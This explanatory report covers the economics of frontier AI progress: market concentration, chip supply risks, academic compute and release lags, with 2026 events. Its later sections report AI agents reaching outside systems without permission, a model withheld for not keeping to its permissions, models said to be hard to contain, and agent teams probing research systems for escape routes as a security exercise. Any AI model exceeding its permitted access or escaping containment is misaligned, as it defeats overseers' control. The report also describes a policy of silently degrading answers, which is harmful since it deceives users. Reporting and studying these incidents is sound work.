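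Developers are more concentrated by country than by company. Akimitsu calculates that the HHI for frontier models by country of origin rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68, and those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,000. A decision by either government could therefore affect dozens of competing models at once, much as one American law changed the terms of AI funding in the 1970s.

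### Losing a single supplier

The most concentrated stages are in chip manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the smallest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory. Even 20 equally strong developers with separate research programmes would depend on the same scanners and packaging lines.

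A sole supplier can hurt its customers by charging more or by failing to deliver. Let $C$ be the cost of a product, $p_i$ the price of an input and $\theta_i$ the input's share of the cost. Akimitsu uses a standard result:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

A small percentage rise in the price of an input therefore raises the cost of the product by that percentage times the input's share. Suppose the metal gallium made up 0.01% of a chip's cost. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only about 0.09% more. But a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip at all. For cheap, essential inputs, the main danger is a loss of supply. (Memory and packaging account for much more of the cost of an AI chip, so their prices matter too.)

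If ASML stopped delivering scanners, chip factories could keep using the ones they had for as long as they could maintain them. Output would level off but wouldn't collapse. Compute would still grow, but much more slowly, as it would if companies stopped increasing their spending.

Losing TSMC's packaging would be much worse. If the supply of new AI chips fell to a tenth of last year's, the world's stock of AI compute would grow by about 7% in a year instead of more than tripling. Developers could still use existing data centres to train models and look for better algorithms. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress eventually slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, and 7% a year is about 6% of the current growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If the outage lasted for years, that would be close to a stall. It would affect all the leading developers, so having more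 of them would offer little protection. Other companies could build packaging lines, but probably not quickly.

Natural disasters provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a supplier fails, because they strike companies regardless of how well the companies were doing. Research that Akimitsu cites found that disasters caused large losses for the affected suppliers' customers, mainly where the input was specialised and hard to replace. This is evidence that supplier failures harm customers in general, but not evidence about AI chips in particular.

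AI has already lost part of its supply of one input, gallium. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began to license exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, but the ECI kept rising. This was a mild test because the ban was aimed at the United States, while factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips.

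China dominates gallium supply because of costs and investment decisions rather than geology. Refineries can recover gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite and zinc, and by one estimate existing operations could supply five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Governments could pay for spare capacity, but they would have to do so well before a crisis.

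### Fixed costs and the profits that fund research

Economists have long disagreed about whether concentration speeds innovation. In 1942 Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power could be the main source of innovation, because their profits pay for research and the prospect of a temporary monopoly makes risky projects worth attempting.

The costs of frontier AI favour large firms. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether the market could tip towards a few of them. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that developers pay hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model but relatively little each time someone uses it. The same model can edit text, write code or help with a diagnosis, so a company with more customers in more industries can spread the training cost more widely.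 The early leaders have also secured large amounts of compute, private data and scarce researchers.

If ten equal developers combined their compute into one training run, the power law that Fogelson and colleagues use implies that the error that training can remove would be about 30% lower than each could achieve alone. That would be a large one-off gain for the best model, but the developers would give up nine other models and some of the chance to discover a better method.

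Concentration can also build on itself. Better models attract more users, whose data help the developer improve the next model. Customers who are used to one system may not want to switch. INET adds that the leading developer could benefit most as better AI speeds up AI research. If this feedback became strong enough, frontier progress could speed up while the number of companies near the frontier fell.

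Schumpeter's argument applies less directly when profits are scarce. By October 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks. In the 19 months since GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92%, and some observers thought the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. OpenAI and Anthropic still make operating losses and depend partly on investors who hope for future profits. If investors decided that competition would always keep prices near cost, they might fund less research, so more competition could slow frontier progress even as it made AI cheaper.

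### Monopoly and secrecy

Kenneth Arrow gave the opposite argument in 1962. A monopolist has less to gain from a new product because the product partly replaces one it already sells. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its model and could earn $12 billion from a better one. It would gain $2 billion a year by developing it, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $12 billion. If development cost the equivalent of $5 billion a year, the newcomer would go ahead and a secure monopolist would not.

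A monopolist also has a reason to invest if the newcomer is likely to succeed, because it could lose its $10 billion a year by doing nothing. Arrow's argument therefore applies mainly to companies that feel safe. No frontier developer has that security now, but one with a lasting lead could gain it.

Companies may also keep their methods to themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. After DeepSeek's papers came out, the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning said the best way to learn about large language models was to read what Chinese companies published (quoted in Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research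 and Infrastructure*, 2025).

Secrecy slows research when several companies have to make the same discovery separately. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, and companies began using it almost immediately. If Google had kept the design secret, its rivals might have taken much longer to catch up. But secrecy also increases the reward for a discovery, which could lead companies to spend more on research, and nobody has measured the net effect.

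Rivalry between companies is probably a bigger cause of the secrecy than concentration. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons for a company to publish, including to attract staff and investors and to stop rivals from patenting an idea. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) suggests that the technology giants also used to publish so openly because they mostly worked in neighbouring markets and didn't compete directly. They now sell similar models to the same customers. A monopolist might publish more than they do, because it would have no rivals to copy its work.

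### Many companies, one method

Having more developers helps less if they all rely on the same technique. Suppose today's methods stopped working, and each possible replacement had a 20% chance of success. If six developers each worked on a different replacement, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 74%, assuming the outcomes were independent. If all six chose the same replacement, the chance would be 20%, the same as if one company worked on it alone.

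A single company can support varied research if it gives its teams enough freedom and compute. But INET warns that closer ties between AI developers and large technology companies could mean fewer independent developers and less diverse approaches. That would make a stall more likely if the main method stopped producing gains, even if concentration had sped up progress until then.

Competition can encourage companies to copy one another. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which researchers put too much effort into the dominant technology, because continuing to develop an alternative benefits everyone but rewards the researcher only a little. Races make this worse by favouring ideas that produce results soon. Once a technique leads, companies build chips, software and skills around it, which gives it a further advantage. These theoretical arguments give reason to expect too little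 variety whether there are many competitors or few.

### The inverted U and why it is hard to apply

Schumpeter and Arrow could both be right at different levels of competition. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt tested this with data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, with more weight for those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by how little profit companies made, after allowing for the cost of capital:

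$$\text{competition} = 1 - \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{sales}}$$

Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at both ends, so a graph of the two looked like an upside-down U.

Aghion and his co-authors explained the shape by how close rivals were to one another. When two companies are level, tougher competition makes staying level less profitable, so both try harder to get ahead. A company that is well behind tries less hard, because tougher competition reduces what it could earn by catching up. As competition increases, one of two level rivals is more likely to pull ahead, so more industries have a clear leader. Eventually the discouraging effect on companies that are behind outweighs the encouraging effect on level rivals.

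The leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so they are close to evenly matched. According to this theory, competition should currently be encouraging them to innovate, but that could change if one of them pulled far ahead.

The British finding is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of AI research. Innovation can affect profits as well as be affected by them, so Aghion and his co-authors used policy changes, such as privatisations and the European single market, that altered competition for reasons other than innovation. But the result may not apply everywhere. When the economist Aamir Hashmi later repeated the analysis with American data, he found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation instead.

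It is also impossible to say where AI lies on the British curve. Ignoring the cost of capital, the competition measure for the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.04 for Anthropic and 2.09 for OpenAI. Both values are above 1 because the companies made operating losses, whereas the British industries generally had values slightly below 1. OpenAI's higher value doesn't mean that it faced twice as much competition, since much of its spending went on future products. An HHI can't place AI on the curve either, because according to research that Akimitsu reviews, a market can become more concentrated when efficient companies win customers, with no loss of competition.

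### Universities without compute

Companies have replaced universities as the main builders of large AI models. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 650 notable machine learning models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Universities built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81%. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

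The same team examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Groups with company researchers used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found a similar shift in a 2023 article in *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises their main claim, that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives many of the figures:

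| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Leading conference papers with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by companies, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies' share of the largest models grew much faster than their share of conference papers, as one would expect if compute was the main obstacle for universities. In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Canada's national computing platform could meet only 20% of academics' demand for AI chips.

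Newer figures suggest that the shift has continued, though perhaps not in hiring. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. Taufer and colleagues reported that 71% of AI PhDs took company jobs in 2022. If their figure is comparable with Ahmed's, that share hardly rose after 2020.

Public funding is too small to close the gap at the frontier. According to Brookings, planners proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, an American project to give researchers computing power and data. The whole budget would pay for about five frontier training runs, or less than one a year, at the $500 million each that Bengio and colleagues estimate. Universities can still contribute without building frontier models, by studying and testing existing ones and developing new methods on a small scale.

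Taufer and colleagues argue that AI progress will "eventually stall" without more fundamental research, but they don't estimate when. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, whose members include university departments that would benefit from more public funding. Some history supports their argument. American public grants helped pay for early work on reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on, and backpropagation was known for decades before large computers made it so useful. The transformer is a counterexample, since a company invented it and other companies soon adopted it.

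All these figures describe trends and can't show how fast AI would have improved if universities had kept their earlier share. Besiroglu and colleagues came closer to testing the role of compute by analysing about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning. A 10% increase in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by academics alone, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. This correlation can't show whether rising costs drove academics out or companies moved into those areas because they looked profitable, and then wrote more about large computers.

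### Whether companies have narrowed research

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure how varied AI research was. They took 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, identified those on AI, and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into topics. They then calculated diversity in several ways. One was an HHI with topics in place of companies. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also allows for how different the topics are:

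$$D = \sum_{i \ne j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, based on how often they appear in the same papers. In a field split equally between two topics, the index is 0.45 if the topics are very different (a distance of 0.9) and 0.05 if they are nearly the same (a distance of 0.1). The HHI would be 5,000 in both cases.

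On these two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed roughly flat from 2017. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, did not show this pattern. The evidence supports stagnation more than a general narrowing, and it ends more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

Research involving companies was narrower than the rest. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), while academics wrote relatively more about medicine, law and ethics.

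The difference was less clear in a comparison of 188 organisations that allowed for how many papers each had published. Most of the 18 versions of this analysis gave a negative estimate for companies, but by the published test statistics only five were significant at the usual 5% level. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Large, prestigious groups may concentrate on the dominant method whether or not they are companies.

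Companies could also influence academics without employing them. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. That could encourage academics to follow companies' interests, though these papers may be cited more because companies have better resources or choose topics that were already popular.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared how academics and companies handled papers and the accompanying code in four areas of AI, and found less sign that company habits had taken over. Purely academic work still made up most of the literature and differed a good deal from work with company authors. Mixed teams behaved more like companies, and their papers and code were more successful. Companies might have changed how their academic partners worked, or the partnerships might have attracted academics who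 already worked that way.

These studies make it plausible that companies narrow the range of topics in AI research, but they can't show how much variety the field would have had without company involvement. A causal study would need something that changed companies' involvement in some areas of AI but had no other effect on what researchers there chose to study, and none of these studies has that. They also can't measure diversity in work that companies never publish.

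### How long a lead lasts

The leading developers have so far found it hard to stay ahead. Anthropic took the ECI record from OpenAI in February 2024, and OpenAI had it back by September. Google took it in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in December, Anthropic held it by June 2026, and OpenAI took it again in September. The record therefore changed hands at least six times in three and a half years. It can't have changed hands more than 14 times, because only seven record-setting models came from developers other than OpenAI, and each could account for at most two changes. On average, the lead changed every three to seven months.

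The group of leaders has changed as well. In 2023, *Who is leading in AI?* found that Google, OpenAI and Meta led AI research on important measures. Since then, Anthropic has set five ECI records and Meta has set none. This is evidence that a lead can be lost, but it doesn't show that competition caused AI's rapid progress. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around the time Anthropic first took the lead, but reasoning models appeared in the same year and could also explain the faster rise.

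Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models on the ECI by about four months, or about five points at the recent rate of progress. If all the developers of closed models stopped work, the developers of open-weight models might reach the present frontier fairly soon. They could find it harder to go beyond that, because some of them rely on distillation from stronger models.

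Open models also let academics do research they couldn't afford if they had to train the models themselves. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. But such releases spread research on the dominant kind of model, so they may increase the number of researchers without increasing the variety of methods.

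In January 2025 Caputo expected that if larger pre-training runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains, many more companies would produce frontier models. Pre-training has since become less central, but the expected increase in companies hasn't happened. The data in Akimitsu contain 168 frontier models for 2024 and 164 for 2025, and the same three companies have set all the ECI records. Reinforcement learning and longer answers also take a lot of compute, which may explain why the change of method didn't make frontier models easier to build.

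Some new laboratories are working on different methods. Yann LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research, to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change rather than which word comes next. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs works on models of three-dimensional space, and a startup called Inception generates text by refining a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. None of them has set an ECI record, but that is a demanding test for a young method. Neural networks, for example, took 26 years from the 1986 paper on backpropagation to the contest win that began the present boom.

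## How release decisions and training pauses affect progress and what outsiders see of it

The companies that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also decide when anyone else can use their models. If they start to wait longer before each release, outsiders see slower progress even though the research continues at the same pace. Companies can also pause training, which slows the research itself. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their best models and paused some of their training, so a flat stretch in public results could have come from delayed releases, paused training or something else.

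### The arithmetic of release lag

Let $I(t)$ be the internal frontier's score at time $t$ and $\ell(t)$ the release lag. The public frontier $P(t)$ is the internal frontier as it stood one lag earlier:

$$P(t) = I\big(t-\ell(t)\big)$$

If the internal frontier rises at a steady rate $g$, the public frontier rises at

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = g\left(1-\frac{d\ell}{dt}\right)$$

The lag, however long, affects this rate only while it is changing. With $g$ at 15 ECI points a year, a constant lag of eight months puts the public frontier ten points behind, but it still rises by 15 points a year.

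To illustrate with invented lags, suppose that over a year developers go from holding models for two months before release to holding them for eight. If their models improve by a steady 15 points a year, outsiders see a gain of only 7.5 points, because the lag grows by half a month every month. If the lag then shrinks back to two months over the next six months, outsiders see progress at a rate of 30 points a year. Someone who followed only public models would conclude that AI progress had slowed by half and then sped up fourfold, although the developers' own rate of progress never changed.

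For the public frontier to stop, the lag has to grow by a month every month. All the leading developers would have to hold back their better models at the same time, since any one of them could move the frontier by releasing one. They might do so for a few months, but holding back for two years would mean each giving up two years of sales from better models. Hidden progress is therefore a much better explanation for a short flat spell than for a long one.

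The gap can also widen when progress speeds up, even if release policy stays the same. With a four-month lag, the gap is five points if progress is 15 points a year, and ten points if it is 30.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Until then, outsiders could judge the full model fairly well because OpenAI had published its method and test results. Two researchers at Brown University released their own copy in August.

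OpenAI waited nearly as long to release GPT-4, though few people knew it at the time. According to the company's system card, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then tested and adjusted it until the release on 14 March 2023. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for the last five weeks of that wait, but Microsoft didn't confirm this until release day.

Outsiders can also overlook progress in models that are publicly available. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seeing only marginal improvements since GPT-4, then reconsidering when reasoning models appeared. It also describes a widening gap between AI's "public face" and what AI could do. Anyone could use some of those models, so the gap existed mainly because people weren't paying attention to them.

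### Restricted and cancelled releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it "too dangerous" to release. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* dismisses the phrase as a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used for GPT-2. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic published scores consistent with an unusually capable model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes these scores from Anthropic's graph, which uses the company's own version of the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

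But outsiders could not tell from the scores how much Anthropic's research had sped up. If the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose 1.86-fold, and if it began with Opus 4.6, it rose 4.28-fold. The jump could also come from a change in how long Anthropic held models before announcing them. At the earlier rate of nearly 16 points a year, eight points take about six months, so steady progress could produce the same jump if Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 about four months longer than Mythos Preview. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know when each model finished training.

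OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on different terms for different abilities. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 3 September it began to offer Astra to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. Outsiders could therefore measure its mathematics and programming soon after launch, but had to rely on OpenAI and a few approved testers for information about its hacking, the ability that had worried the company most.

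Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted initial access. Outsiders learn from such an announcement that the model existed by that date and what the developer claims about it, but most can't check the claims.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. Outsiders could infer that OpenAI had trained a successor to GPT-6 Astra, but not how capable it was. The cancellation probably had little effect on the public frontier, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

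OpenAI has revealed more about an unreleased model by publishing the model's mathematics than in any other way. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can verify these proofs without access to the model, which makes them much stronger evidence than a score in a press release. They don't show how many problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how good it is at anything else. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

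Anthropic made a similar disclosure in November. Its mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites the proof as a public sign of how powerful the companies' internal models have become. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The number of sources makes the claim credible, but they are unnamed, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement.

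### How long models wait

Some of these cases give only a minimum for the release lag. The model in the last row is one of several unreleased Anthropic models that The Indian Express lists from METR's investigation inside the company.

| Model | Earliest date at which it demonstrably existed | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | almost 9 months |
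| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | from September 2026 | at least 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | none by early November 2026 | at least 3 months |

Some of the starting dates in the table mark an announcement and others the end of training, so they aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the table doesn't show that developers now wait longer than they used to. Unreleased models aren't new either, as METR also found one from 2022 at Anthropic. But capabilities have been rising about twice as fast since 2024 as before, so a wait of the same length now hides about twice as much progress.

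Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. They allow a rough check of how well public releases track the internal frontier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If both numbers were exact and described the public and internal frontiers, the formula would imply a lag that grew by 1.3 months a year, because 1.7 is 89% of 1.9. The margin of error on METR's figure is much larger than the difference between the two numbers, so the 1.3 months isn't a measurement. Still, someone who had only the public models would have estimated Anthropic's pace fairly accurately but misjudged its current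 level.

### Motives for holding a model back

According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely think the newest models are unsafe. They told Mills the models had become hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted their companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

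Holding a model back also has commercial advantages. It prevents rivals from distilling the model. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then dropped it after researchers complained. A developer can also keep its best model as a research tool. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. But a developer that believed the gain was even a small fraction of that estimate would have a strong reason to use the model before its competitors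 could.

In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov used GPT-5 to argue that a company sometimes lacks the equipment to serve a large model to everyone. A large model runs cheaply only on chips that share a lot of memory. Nvidia's newest racks link 14 to 20 terabytes, while a group of eight older chips has at most 1.4. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its flagship, and to limit any larger one through high prices or usage caps, until enough of the new racks were running. Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a company is holding a model back because it is short of racks or because of safety concerns.

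Developers that keep their models internal could make faster progress for a while, because they could use chips for research that would otherwise serve customers. But they would also lose revenue. Developers that still make operating losses and owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing can't give up sales for long, so their need for revenue puts some limit on how far the release lag can grow.

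### What developers let outsiders see

METR has had a better view of internal models than almost any other outsider. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR began its eleven-week investigation at Anthropic in August. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

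Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained why in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

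The redactions make it harder to judge whether progress will stall. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. This is perhaps the best-informed outside judgement on whether frontier progress is about to slow, but Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so nobody else can check it.

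Public and private versions of the same document can also leave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't know how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

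Such reports also go out of date quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* deals with an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR was still revising the review in late April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's disclosure in November took a different form. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the history of the measure that the company uses to track pre-training:

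$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

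A single internal measure of progress can be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The ECI record rose by more than 25 points over that period, because the gains came from reasoning and other training that perplexity doesn't capture. Anyone who had watched only perplexity would have reported a stall. Since GPT-5.3, perplexity has improved quickly, and an internal model is already well ahead of GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 improvement to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a small part of it to automation. Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

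Comparing companies would be harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,600 has a loss of about 0.63. Companies could correct for this by measuring the loss per character, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no such figures from any other developer.

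### The pauses of 2026

The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, during tests or training, reached external computer systems without permission. OpenAI's first pause came in the summer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and tests continued afterwards, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI started the biggest of these on 28 August. It had also stopped using frontier models for research jobs that let them run code, and described the "great cost and delays to frontier research" of tighter security.

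A second pause began on 20 September and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the public learned of it 22 days after it happened.

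Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In November a spokesperson told Mills that the company had also delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. None of these measures stopped a company's research altogether.

### Whether any measure shows the pauses

The pauses were too short to show up in a capability index. At 15 ECI points a year, complete halts of two weeks and 11 days would together reduce progress by about one point, while a single model's score is usually uncertain by two or three points either way. The summer pause fell within the 86 days when no model beat Claude Fable 5, but the record had gone unbroken for longer in 2025 without a known pause. When GPT-6 Astra broke the record in 2026, it also scored slightly above the trend.

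Other evidence also gives no sign of a large effect. Anthropic finished training two models between August and October, despite its suspensions, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after its September pause ended. Both companies might have moved faster without the interruptions, but outsiders don't have their original schedules. OpenAI's perplexity figures can't show whether it would have, because the company mainly paused reinforcement learning.

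A pause can also cost less time than it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose compute keeps growing whatever it does:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

$F$ is capability, $K$ is total compute and $x$ is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The function $\phi(F)$ allows for the possibility that better models speed up research, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much extra compute helps. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, $\varepsilon$ is one half, and a period of rapid progress takes 18 months at full speed.

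With these numbers, a six-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only about 2.4 months, because the developer comes back to twice as much compute. The same pause after a year of progress delays it by about 4.4 months, and a two-week pause at the start delays it by about five days. These results assume that new chips keep arriving. If investors responded to a pause by cutting spending, the developer would lose the advantage of the extra compute. Gan's figures describe a scenario and don't estimate what will happen.

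### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. According to Gan's summary of the essay, Amodei thought slower progress could give safety researchers an extra year or two. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes him as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

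Pachocki's essay also proposed that developers agree on common limits, measured partly by perplexity, and not exceed them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Gan sets out four other options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table compares all five.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models and use all compute for customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
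| Compute floors | Reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each company uses its compute for |
| Older research models | Use only models at least, say, nine months old for AI research | Which models researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below, say, 1% per company | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |
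| Common limit | Stop at an agreed level until monitoring improves | Comparable scores from every developer |

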